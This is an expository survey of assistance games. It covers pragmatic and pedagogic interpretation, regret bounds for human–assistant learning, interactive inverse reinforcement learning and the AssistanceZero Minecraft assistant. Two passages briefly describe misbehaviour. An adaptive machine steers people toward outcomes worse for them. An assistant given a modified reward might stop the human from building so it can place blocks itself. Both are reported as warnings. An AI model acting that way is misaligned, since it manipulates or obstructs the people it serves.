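An algorithm called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response checks the conditions and finds the policies. It computes how the literal assistant would respond to each human action, then finds the teaching human's best actions for each goal. It reports failure if two goals share an action or if a signal lowers the reward. Its running time is proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|, the number of goals multiplied by the number of human actions and the number of assistant actions. With four goals and four actions for each agent, that is 64 combinations. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this as no harder than planning for a goal the assistant already knows.

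But the conditions are strict. Every goal needs at least one signal of its own, so there can't be more goals than human actions. The paperclips game doesn't meet the conditions, because the human sometimes gives up a little of her own output to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open what to do when one action is the best signal for several goals and so only narrows them down. They also leave open how to extend the algorithm to signals spread over several turns. They tested the algorithm by computing beliefs for many priors and levels of rationality in the block game, without human participants.

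### The earlier kitchen simulations

Fisac and colleagues adapted the pairing of a teaching human with a pragmatic assistant from psychological research on teaching. In that research, the teacher wants the learner to believe the right thing, whereas the cook in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example only wants to get dinner made.

Fisac and colleagues looked for a fixed point instead of stopping after a set number of levels. At the fixed point, the cook chooses her actions knowing how the robot will interpret them, and the robot's interpretation is correct for a cook who chooses that way. They found it by working backwards from the end of the game. This still requires planning over every belief the robot might hold, a step that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac later avoided for their special class of games.

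In the earlier scenario where the cook waits instead of adding spinach, the robot at first believes she wants salad. She takes the same actions whether the robot is literal or pragmatic, but the pair finishes the soup only if the robot is pragmatic.

Fisac and colleagues also computed success rates for games with four recipes. In the standard condition, the cook acted as an expert who ignores what the robot is learning, and the robot interpreted her literally.

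| Simulated cook | Standard condition | Teaching cook, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is large except when the cook is very noisy. But both the cook and the robot change between the two conditions, so the table does not show how a pragmatic robot would do with a cook who is not teaching. Malik and colleagues' later games included mismatched pairs, and in those games the robot's assumption usually mattered less than whether the human taught.

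### If the person is not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when the robot does not know whether the person is teaching. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement. If grass were allowed, a person who was teaching would have walked on it to show this, so a pragmatic robot concludes that grass is forbidden. But a person who was not thinking about the robot might have taken the pavement anyway.

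They prove a ranking that holds in any game where both partners receive the same payoff. From best to worst, the pairs are:

1. pragmatic robot, teaching human
2. literal robot, teaching human
3. literal robot, non-teaching human
4. pragmatic robot, non-teaching human

The proof compares each neighbouring pair in the ranking, and neighbours can tie. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to the teaching human, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot does. The literal robot does at least as well with the teaching human as with the non-teaching human, because teaching is supposed to improve on acting alone. The literal robot is also by definition the best response to the non-teaching human, so it does at least as well with her as the pragmatic robot does. Therefore, interpreting a teacher literally is never worse than interpreting a non-teacher pragmatically.

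The block game follows this ranking. The table gives average scores for three priors, calculated from the payoffs above and assuming the partners make no mistakes.

| Assistant | Human | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | teaching | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Literal | teaching | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Literal | not teaching | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Pragmatic | not teaching | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

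The pragmatic assistant scores badly with non-teachers because half of the non-teachers who want B put their block at the side. The assistant takes this as a sign that they want A and spoils the shape.

The proof shows that the literal assistant has the better worst case, but a designer may care more about the average, which depends on how many people teach. At b = 0.2, the pragmatic assistant does better on average if more than half of people teach. That threshold is about 89 percent at b = 0.05 and about 14 percent at b = 0.3. When b is above one third, the two assistants act identically.

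Milli and Dragan's human data, which are harder to dismiss, come from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), first presented in 2016. Sixty people moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours could be safe or deduct 2 points per step, which gave eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. Half only did the task. The others also knew that another person would watch their route and use what it taught them on a different grid. Participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were teaching visited several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back and forth between safe colours.

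Milli and Dragan gave these routes to a literal and a pragmatic robot and measured how often each robot's best guess was the true reward function. The pragmatic robot did worse with non-teachers than the literal robot did with teachers, as the theory predicts. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with human teachers, although the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers, who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better.

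One reason was that some of the teachers did not behave like the model teacher. The teaching model fit only 70 percent of them better than the non-teaching model did, whereas the non-teaching model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the non-teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70 percent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so the mixture explains only part of the result. The real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

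*The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, by Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025), describes one way people can depart from such models. Students could walk to a target themselves or send a partner one word describing it, such as "circle". When a barrier made another circle hard for the partner to reach, students in the simpler trials sent the ambiguous word 91 percent of the time, apparently trusting the partner to ignore the hard-to-reach circle. A simulated speaker based on a standard model of pragmatic language never sent it.

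When Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixed model that predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, its guesses did not improve. They show with a small example that better prediction can even make inference worse. Suppose only people with goal B ever take a certain action. A model can badly misjudge how often they take it, and the robot will still infer B correctly whenever it sees the action. When people with either goal might take an action, the inference depends on the action's relative probability under each goal, and a model that predicts well overall can still misjudge those probabilities.

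The robots in this test only watched. Unlike in an assistance game, the participants could not see what a robot had concluded and correct it. They also believed they were teaching a person.

### The argument from control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this objection in their discussion of earlier work. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome because it responds more strongly to what they do, whether or not its model of them is accurate.

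This is true in the block game. With the pragmatic assistant, a human gets A by placing her block at the side and B by placing it on top, whatever the prior. With the literal assistant and a prior below one third, she gets B either way. She benefits from the pragmatic assistant even if she isn't trying to teach, because anyone who wants A would put her block at the side anyway.

But someone who wants B and is not thinking about the assistant may also put her block at the side. The literal assistant would then complete her shape, but the pragmatic one would spoil it. She could get B by choosing the top, but she would need to know how the assistant will interpret her choice. The reply is therefore right that pragmatic assistants have a real advantage, but the risk that Milli and Dragan describe remains.

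The argument from control is much stronger if the prior may be wrong. Suppose the assistant assigns goal A a prior probability of 0.2, but people want A half the time and nobody teaches. The literal assistant still always builds B and averages 1 point, while the pragmatic assistant averages 1.5. This does not contradict Milli and Dragan's proof. The proof assumes that the literal assistant is the best response to people who don't teach, and that assumption fails here because the prior is wrong.

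The choice of assistant therefore depends on how much the designer trusts the prior and how many users will teach. A person who uses the non-literal assistant repeatedly may also discover that the top means B, but experience would not help her get A from the literal assistant if its prior stayed the same.

### Whether human helpers interpret actions pragmatically

Fisac and colleagues expected pragmatic robots to suit people because people already teach and interpret one another this way. The evidence that people teach this way is fairly good. *Showing versus Doing* found it in people who were told to teach, and *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) found something similar in people who weren't.

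In an online game, 80 pairs of people each played ten rounds with coloured blocks in three rooms. One player had a secret goal from a set of 48, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The other could help by moving a block, or pass. In one layout, two opening moves bring the first player equally close to her goal, but one is consistent with six possible goals and the other with twelve. Players' useful opening moves tended to rule out more goals than randomly chosen useful moves would have.

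The helpers were cautious, passing on more than 40 percent of their first turns and less often as the game went on. A model helper that interprets moves literally, but tends to pass when the two likeliest goals are close in likelihood, matched their behavior better than one without that tendency. Kumar and Steyvers did not test a model of a pragmatic helper, so some helpers may have interpreted the opening moves pragmatically and still been unsure. With 48 goals, even an informative first move usually leaves several candidates. The game does not meet Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's conditions, and passing was often sensible.

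A more direct test used the same grid routes that Milli and Dragan gave to their robots. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed each route to new participants and asked them which colours were safe. They told some participants that the person taking the route knew she was being watched and was trying to show which colours were safe. This raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.14. The odds rose more, by a factor of 1.5, when the person had actually been teaching.

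If the instruction had worked only by making observers interpret the routes pragmatically, it should have helped with teachers and helped less, or even hurt, with non-teachers. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, so the instruction may have made people watch more carefully. The result is weak evidence for pragmatic interpretation, and the observers only made judgements and did not have to help anyone.

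People may also be less likely to recognise a signal when it is an ordinary part of the task. Gong, Jiang and colleagues, in *Communicating through Acting*, showed 30 students one-second videos of everyday actions such as drinking from a mug. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the actions 4.23 for communicativeness when the actor held the object, 5.29 when she made the same movement with the object nearby on the table, and 3.87 when no object was in sight. The comparison is loose because the gestures were not part of a shared task. But the free signals in the block game are all useful placements, so a human helper might see them only as steps in building a shape.

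With language, people do draw such inferences, and they adjust them to the speaker. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, describe an experiment where people built block structures from written instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. The natural guess is that the missing detail is the same as in the previous structure. One speaker left out details only when this guess was right, but when the other speaker left them out, the guess was usually wrong. Builders, who saw the intended structure after every attempt, were less confident about incomplete instructions from the unreliable speaker.

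An assistant could try to do the same with actions by inferring both what a person wants and whether she is teaching. Ho and colleagues built a model observer of this kind in *Communication in Action*. Given the grid routes, it attributed more communicative intent to the people who had been teaching than to those who had not, and it learned more about the safe colours from the teachers' routes.

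## Repeated games in which both partners learn

In the block game, the human and the assistant get one chance to understand each other. Partners who work together repeatedly can learn from their mistakes, and a code that neither would have guessed at first can become reliable with use. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out how well two such learners can do, and how fast they can reach that level, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*.

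The game lasts T rounds. In each round the human sees a goal θ and acts. The assistant sees her action but not the goal, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The goal may change every round in any pattern, as long as the pattern does not depend on what the partners do.

The human knows the goal, so she can work out afterwards what reward any pair of actions would have earned. The assistant learns only the reward for its own response, and if that was zero, it cannot tell which response would have been better. This is still more feedback than in the founding model, where the assistant never sees the reward. It lets the assistant learn which response tends to be rewarded after each human action, without needing a list of goals or a model of the human.

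### Many codes would work

Suppose a cook wants one of four dishes each evening. She picks a knife, a pot or a pan, and the assistant then fetches stock, greens or bread. The pair earns a reward of 1 if the dish needs what the assistant fetched. Her choice of tool earns nothing and serves only as a signal.

| The assistant fetches | Soup | Stew | Salad | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stock | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
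| greens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bread | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy for the cook assigns one of three tools to each of four dishes, so she has 3⁴ = 81 policies. A policy for the assistant assigns one of three responses to each of the three tools, so it has 3³ = 27. There are 81 × 27 = 2,187 joint policies. With ten dishes, five tools and five responses, there would be about 30 billion.

Twelve of the assistant's 27 policies include both stock and greens, and any of those lets the cook get help with every dish. The partners want the same thing and have many good solutions, but they still have to settle on the same one. Suppose she uses the pot to ask for stock and the assistant brings greens. If she then switches to the knife while the assistant switches to bringing stock for the pot and greens for the knife, both have adapted sensibly but they still misunderstand each other. Biswas, Kalwar and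 colleagues (2026) warn in *NestRL*, a study of robots that train with adaptive partners, that mutual adaptation can oscillate or drift in this way without settling.

In most tasks the human's action also produces something directly, so a good code has to balance what she produces herself against the help her action brings, as in the paperclips game.

### Assistance regret

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by comparing the pair with the best fixed joint policy, chosen in hindsight by someone who knows the whole sequence of goals. They call the shortfall assistance regret:

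R = α · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πᴴₜ, πᴬₜ; θₜ).

The maximum runs over all pairs of policies. The second sum is what the learners earned with the policies they used each round. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the best total they have to match. If the best code would have earned 100 over 100 evenings and the pair earned 70, their regret is 30 for α = 1 and −7 for α = 0.63.

Early mistakes are unavoidable, so the aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The benchmark may still be far from perfect, because even the best fixed code cannot distinguish ten goals with two signals.

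### Diminishing returns

Once the assistant's policy is fixed, the cook only has to pick the tool that leads to the best result for each dish. To find a good joint policy, a planner therefore needs to compare only the assistant's 27 policies. That number also grows exponentially, however, as the number of human actions increases.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat an assistant policy as a set of available options, each pairing a human action with the response it brings. For a given goal, the value of a set S is the reward of its best option:

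V(S; θ) = max r(aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), over the pairs (aᴴ, aᴬ) in S.

Adding an option to the set helps only with goals that the existing options serve less well. In the kitchen, bread helps with two dishes if the assistant offers nothing else. If stock is already on offer, bread adds only the sandwich, and if greens are also on offer, it adds nothing. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and good approximate methods exist for maximising them. The planner must also choose only one response to each human action.

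The planner first solves an easier problem in which options can be partly available. It then treats the fractions as probabilities and draws an actual policy from them, which loses value. Suppose each of three tools brings bread with a share of one third. The easier problem adds the shares and counts a sandwich as fully served. But if the planner draws the response to each tool independently, the chance that at least one tool brings bread is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. With more tools and smaller shares, the chance falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, where e is the base of natural logarithms.

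### What the pair can achieve

The main theorem gives polynomial-time learning algorithms for both partners. Their regret, for α = 1 − 1/e, grows roughly as T^(3/4), so in the long run the pair earns on average at least about 63 percent of what the best joint policy would. If the partners share a code for announcing policy changes, regret grows only as about T^(1/2), and no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

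Reducing the average loss per round tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds at the slower rate and 100 times as many at the faster one.

The 63 percent is a lower bound for every game, and many pairs would do better. How much it improves on ignoring the human's signals depends on how many signals she has. When her actions serve only as signals, an assistant that always gives the single best response, whatever she does, earns at least half of the optimum if she has two signals, but may earn only a twentieth if she has twenty.

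No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether RP = NP is an open question closely related to P versus NP. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to find the k sets in a collection that together contain the most elements. In the kitchen, each thing the assistant can fetch corresponds to the set of dishes it suits. A cook with k signals can request at most k different things, so choosing the best code means choosing the k sets that cover the most dishes. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard.

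So the obstacle remains even if one planner controls both partners and knows how often each dish comes up, but it applies only as games grow large. A computer can check all 27 assistant policies, and the exact methods of Malik and colleagues can handle somewhat bigger games.

### A steady human and a quick assistant

In this scheme, the human runs the planner herself. She computes a good joint policy from the goals she has seen so far and plays her half of it. The assistant does not know the policy. It keeps a separate record for each human action of which responses have led to reward, and it gives more weight to recent results.

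Each time the human changes her plan, some of her actions take on new meanings, which the assistant has to learn. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's regret is at most the regret of the human's plan, plus the loss from the assistant having to keep up with it, plus a small term for bad luck. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss from keeping up with p different plans over T rounds is √(Tp). The human has to change her plan sometimes to use what she learns about which goals come up, but if she changed it every round, p would equal T and the bound would be T, which guarantees nothing.

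The planner changes its solution about √T times over T rounds, and the assistant's loss from adapting to these changes is about √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 changes and a loss of about 1,000. To keep changes rare, the planner tends to stay with its current solution unless the evidence against it is strong. It also reuses the same random numbers whenever it draws a policy, so that it doesn't change the code by accident.

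With a shared code, the human can announce the new plan so the assistant does not have to relearn. Before play, the partners agree on a random string of actions that means "new plan" and on a way to spell out any assistant policy in actions. If the game has 10,000 rounds and each partner has three actions, the string is 17 actions long and spelling out the policy takes three more. The string is long enough that the probability of the human producing it by accident during normal work is at most 1 in 10,000.

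During those 20 rounds her actions don't reveal the current goal, so the pair may earn nothing. By the same rough count, the pair would lose up to 2,000 rounds to 100 announcements, more than it would lose to the relearning they replace. The code helps only in very long games. Over 100 million rounds, the pair would lose at most about 370,000 rounds to announcements, compared with about a million to relearning. Whether a pair can reach the faster rate without agreeing on anything beforehand is an open question.

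Earlier theoretical work also found that collaboration is easier to learn when the partner changes gradually. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that knows the reward but not how its partner will behave. The agent's average regret shrinks to zero if the partner's policy changes only slightly between episodes. If the policy may change abruptly every time, achieving this is as hard as learning parity with noise, a well-known problem with no known fast algorithm.

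Some evidence from people suggests that a fast-adapting machine lets the human lead. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had 20 people move a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible while a machine adapted its own hidden action. When the machine adapted slowly, the pair ended up near a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing alone. When it adapted fast, they reached the outcome game theory predicts when the human leads and the machine follows, which was better for the human.

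But the machine in this experiment had its own objective. In another version, it learned how people responded to its policies and steered them to the outcome that was best for it but worse for them, even though they kept responding well to what they saw. An assistant that shares the human's reward has no reason to do this, so the result is a warning about machines given the wrong reward.

### Goals that depend on past play

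The guarantees fail if the goals can depend on what the partners have done. Suppose there are three goals and two signals, and the pair earns 1 when the assistant names the right goal. In hindsight, the best code assigns one signal to each of the two most common goals, so the assistant is right at least two thirds of the time.

If an opponent who knows how the partners are likely to play chooses the goal each round, the pair succeeds at most half the time on average. To succeed more than half the time on two of the goals, the pair needs a separate signal for each, which the assistant usually interprets correctly. That uses up both signals, so the pair succeeds less than half the time on the third goal, and the opponent picks that one. The pair's exact regret is therefore at least (2/3 − 1/2)T = T/6.

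The opponent allows the pair at most one half per round. In this small game, the pair could still reach 63.2 percent of the best code's reward, since that is only 0.42 per round. That share is out of reach with five goals and four signals, because the best code is then right at least 80 percent of the time, and 63.2 percent of that is at least 0.506.

Real goals often depend on what happened before. A cook who was served salad three days running may want soup. The proof's guarantee then no longer applies to her and the assistant. But she is not trying to defeat the assistant, so the worst case is a poor guide to how well they would do.

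### Letting the learner choose the situation

In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner is responsible for making the human's actions informative, a task that the methods described so far leave to the human. The goal stays the same throughout, and the learner never sees the reward. At the start of each episode, the learner announces its policy and the human plans her best response. The learner's choice of policy changes the situation she faces and therefore what her behaviour reveals.

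In one example, the partners move a cart around a grid of 49 cells to collect three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3. Only the human knows where the rewards are. She steers the cart, but all the doors are locked, and at each step the learner can open two of them, so its policy defines a maze. If the maze leads only to the left half of the grid, her route shows which places on the left she prefers but almost nothing about the right. A different maze gives information about a different part of the reward function.

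The learner keeps every reward function under which all the human's past responses would have been optimal. It picks one, announces the policy that would be best if that guess were right, and observes the human's response. It discards the guess if the response doesn't fit it. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that average regret goes to zero if the human responds optimally, breaks ties at random, and, for any guess that leads to a bad joint policy, has at least one best response that would rule it out.

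They also show that a single episode can be enough to confirm a guess about the reward function. If the learner can create any environment, there is always one in which the human's best response fits only the true reward function, up to changes of scale and the addition of a constant. Designing that environment requires already knowing the true reward function, so the result only helps the learner check a guess it already has. A helper with a few doors also has far less control over the environment than the result requires.

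A human who makes mistakes complicates the learner's choice. Suppose she can go straight to a reward worth 3, or enter a side room where she gets 1 if the learner helps and 0 if it doesn't. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and the learner commits to helping, the expected reward is 2.76. If it commits to not helping, she enters the side room less often and the expected reward rises to 2.86. But once she is in the side room, helping is better. No single policy is therefore best from every starting point, which rules out the usual efficient planning methods, so Kleine Büning and colleagues use approximations.

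In the maze game and in randomly generated tasks with 200 states, the learner did much better when it could vary its policy than when it inferred the reward from responses to one policy. With noisy partners, more routes through the same maze also helped, but routes through new mazes helped more. All the partners were simulated, and the averages cover only five or ten runs. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the same idea for learners that choose the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations.

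### What the models ask of people

Neither model has been tested with people, and there is little related evidence. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found only seven in which human and machine truly adapted to each other.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' approach requires the human to run a complicated planning algorithm, or to have a device that runs it for her. She must also keep to the plan while the assistant is still making mistakes, because the algorithm does not account for how the assistant responds. Some people give up sooner. In one experiment in *Communication and action predictability*, 20 pairs of people played a repeated cooperative game in which they could signal to each other. All the successful pairs signalled in some way. In one unsuccessful pair, one player signalled on almost every trial, which made the signals meaningless, and the partner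 stopped signalling after six blocks of trials. That pair won about as often as chance would predict.

The guarantee for the pair applies only if the human follows the prescribed algorithm. Biswas and colleagues cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. They trained a robot with simulated partners that had themselves learned to adapt. With 25 human participants, it did better than existing methods in a cooking game where the pair could make any of three recipes as long as both chose the same one. Neither partner had a private goal, so the robot only had to agree with the human on a recipe, not find out what she wanted.

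The bounds also become useful only after a very large number of rounds. With three actions each, and with the unknown constant in the T^(3/4) bound set to 1, the bound is larger than T until the pair has played more than a billion rounds. With the shared code, the bound falls below T after about five million rounds. These are worst-case bounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a working relationship of ordinary length.

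People can form codes much faster when they start with a common language. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe photographs to human listeners, who had to pick the right one from a small set. Over games of 20 trials, its descriptions became 41 percent shorter while the listeners' success rate rose by 16 percent. The model needed training that rewarded both success and brevity; when training rewarded success alone, its messages got 7 percent longer over a game. Here the AI knew the target and the person guessed, which is the reverse of an assistance game. Still, the result suggests that the theoretical problem is much harder than most real ones because it starts without any shared meanings.

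The assistant also needs to see the reward after every round, so the person has to rate each result or the task has to produce a score. *First Contact* (2022) shows that an interface can learn some codes without seeing rewards. Its interface starts with a random mapping from a user's signals to actions and adjusts the mapping so that different signals have reliably different effects. Twelve people used it to control a cursor with a distorted mouse, and training took less than half an hour. This works when the person can see the effect of each signal and correct it at once, which is harder when the person sees only a finished result, such as a cooked dinner.

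Kleine Büning and colleagues' method does not need a reward signal, but the human must understand the learner's whole policy before each episode and plan around it. A policy for a maze is easy to show on a screen, but few people could plan around a complete description of how a household robot will act in every situation.

Both models also assume that the human knows what she wants. Chan and colleagues studied a person who is still learning what she likes by trying options, while an assistant sees her choices but not how much she enjoys the results. If she always picks what has seemed best so far and the assistant always picks what she has chosen most often, the two can get stuck permanently on an inferior option. An assistant that occasionally makes her try each of the other options avoids this.

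They also found that a person who chooses badly alone can be very easy to help. Suppose each result is either good or bad, and she repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one. Alone, she would keep returning to inferior options forever. But the assistant can always infer from her next choice whether the last result was good, so it can learn as well as if it had seen the rewards.

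## A Minecraft assistant that infers what a person is building

Partners who play together repeatedly can learn what each other's signals mean, but many tasks come up only once. Someone building a house in the video game Minecraft has a design in mind and may never build it again, so an assistant has to infer the design during construction. Laidlaw and colleagues modeled this task as an assistance game and trained an assistant for it called AssistanceZero.

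The game takes place in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each position holds one of ten block types, including air. On each turn, both partners can wait, move one step, place a block or break one. There is a separate action for each position and block type, more than 20,000 in total. Most are impossible at any given moment because players can reach only nearby blocks.

The goal θ is a complete house design that only the human can see. The designs come from an earlier study in which people built any house they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some of them out of training for testing. They estimate that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, so the assistant cannot keep a probability for each one, as the kitchen assistants did for each recipe.

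The game measures progress by the number of place and break actions still needed to turn the current grid into the design. Both partners gain 1 point for an action that brings the grid one step closer and lose 1 point for an action that takes it one step further away. Mistakes are easy to recover from, because breaking a misplaced block regains the lost point. The same is true of mistakes in the door-opening task of Fern and colleagues.

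### Why a standard method learned to do almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues began with a fixed simulated human that imitated recorded players, which reduces the assistant's problem to a POMDP. They first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant plays many games, and PPO makes an action more likely if the rewards after it were better than expected. PPO does not predict what will happen next.

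PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the design, but learned to build little or nothing when it could not. An untrained assistant places and breaks blocks more or less at random, and most of these actions are wrong, so early on it mainly learns that touching blocks loses points. Waiting is safer, but an assistant that waits never finds out which blocks would have been right.

The reward is also very noisy. It includes points for the human's blocks, which the assistant barely influences. A sensible guess about the design will sometimes lose a point, and an episode can last 1,500 steps, so it is hard to tell which action led to a good result.

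It helped a little to reward the assistant only for its own blocks and to add a training signal about which type of block belonged where. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change abandons the shared reward and could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

They also trained the PPO network to predict the design. The best version built 7.2 percent of the house without this prediction task and 2.8 percent with it. PPO had no procedure for using the prediction to choose its actions.

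### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The search requires the result of each move. In an assistance game, the human's next action and the reward depend on the hidden goal, so the assistant has to predict both.

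The search gets its estimates from a single neural network. The network takes the history of the game so far as input and outputs the probability of choosing each assistant action, the total reward still to come, the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house, and the probability of each human action.

Each simulation then goes as follows:

1. The search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here h is the history, Q is the average result of a in earlier simulations, π is the network's probability for a, N(h, a) counts how often the search has tried a, N(h) counts all tries from that point, and c is a constant. The formula favours actions that have done well, that the network recommends or that the search has rarely tried.
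2. The search draws a human action from the network's predictions and works out the new grid.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible designs.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not seen before. There it uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come, and then updates the averages for all the actions along the way.

During training, the assistant ran 100 simulations before each action and favoured the actions the search had tried most often.

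The assistant's belief about the design is compact, with ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions. These are enough to score a single action, because placing a block changes only one position. If a block is either right or wrong, placing it gains points on average when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Predicting the goal separately makes learning much easier. The designs are known during training, so after each episode the network can learn by comparing its prediction with the correct block at every position, even if the assistant acted poorly. The search can use a prediction as soon as it becomes reliable, without first learning by trial and error that placing the predicted block is worthwhile.

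The search also updates the predicted design after each simulated human action, so it can account for what the assistant will learn later. The rule used by Fern and colleagues did not do this, because it assumed that all uncertainty would be resolved after one step.

### Results in simulation

The table shows the averages over 1,000 test houses with the imitation-based human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
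|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human did about a fifth less work and the pair completed more of the house. Turning off the search after training made no difference, and the assistant still built 27.3 percent of the house using only the network's recommended actions. The search seems to have helped mainly during training, by giving the network better actions to copy. The network also needed memory, since a version that saw only the current state of the game built nothing useful.

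Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by imitation, much as language models are trained. The first learned from 10,000 simulated episodes to predict a builder's next action without seeing the design. Like a code autocomplete tool, it acted only on high-confidence predictions. They made the second by further training the first on recordings of a human expert helping people build, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

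A more realistic simulated human needed 245 actions when working alone, 240 with the autocomplete assistant, 241 with the fine-tuned one and 179 with AssistanceZero. Predicting a person's next block does little to help her, since she was about to place that block herself. The comparison is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the recordings of the expert covered only nine episodes, though Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of them. They did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step for language models, because people would find it hard to judge single actions such as moving left instead of up.

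### The study with people

Sixteen people then built houses with the assistants. Each had a different house and built it five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. Because people get faster at building a familiar house, the order of the conditions varied systematically across participants. Nobody told them what kind of assistant they had.

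Participants rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at an average of 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study was small and included only one human expert, but the difference between the two AI assistants' ratings is large.

Participants were especially impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high. The human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the others. Nobody had programmed a rule for this. A person rarely breaks a block that belongs in her design, so breaking one is strong evidence that it doesn't belong. Because walls in the training houses usually have level tops, that evidence can also change the assistant's prediction for the rest of the row.

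This way, when the assistant makes a mistake, the human has to correct only one or two blocks instead of many. It also helps because the network represents its belief as ten probabilities per position, which cannot directly express that a wall is either three or four blocks high along its whole length. Once the human's action shows the correct height at one position, the network can revise all the others together.

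The expert was still clearly more helpful. Even in simulation, AssistanceZero left about three quarters of the building work to the human. Some of that may be unavoidable, since no helper can know about a decoration before the builder gives some sign of it, but the expert could not see the design either.

### Eight models of the builder

An assistant trained in simulation learns to help the simulated human, so it matters how closely that human resembles a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human. Two learned to maximise the reward. One of these used PPO with some randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero. Three more learned to imitate recordings of five people, using the sessions where they built alone, the sessions where they built with an expert assistant, or both. The last three used piKL, a method that searches a tree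 for rewarding actions but starts from the imitation model's probabilities, which keeps it close to what people tend to do.

The table shows how much of a house each kind of model finished when building alone. It includes only the imitation and piKL models that used all the recordings. Prediction error measures how poorly a model predicted the actions of people building alone.

| Builder | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | Prediction error |
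|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 96% | 99% | 100% | 12.23 |
| AlphaZero | 97% | 100% | 100% | 6.85 |
| Imitation | 17% | 41% | 71% | 1.89 |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 44% | 75% | 91% | 1.98 |
| Real people | 42% | 80% | 95% | – |

The reward-maximising models were far too fast and predicted people badly. If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, the PPO model typically gave a person's next action a probability of about one in 200,000. Guessing uniformly among all the actions in the game would have predicted people better.

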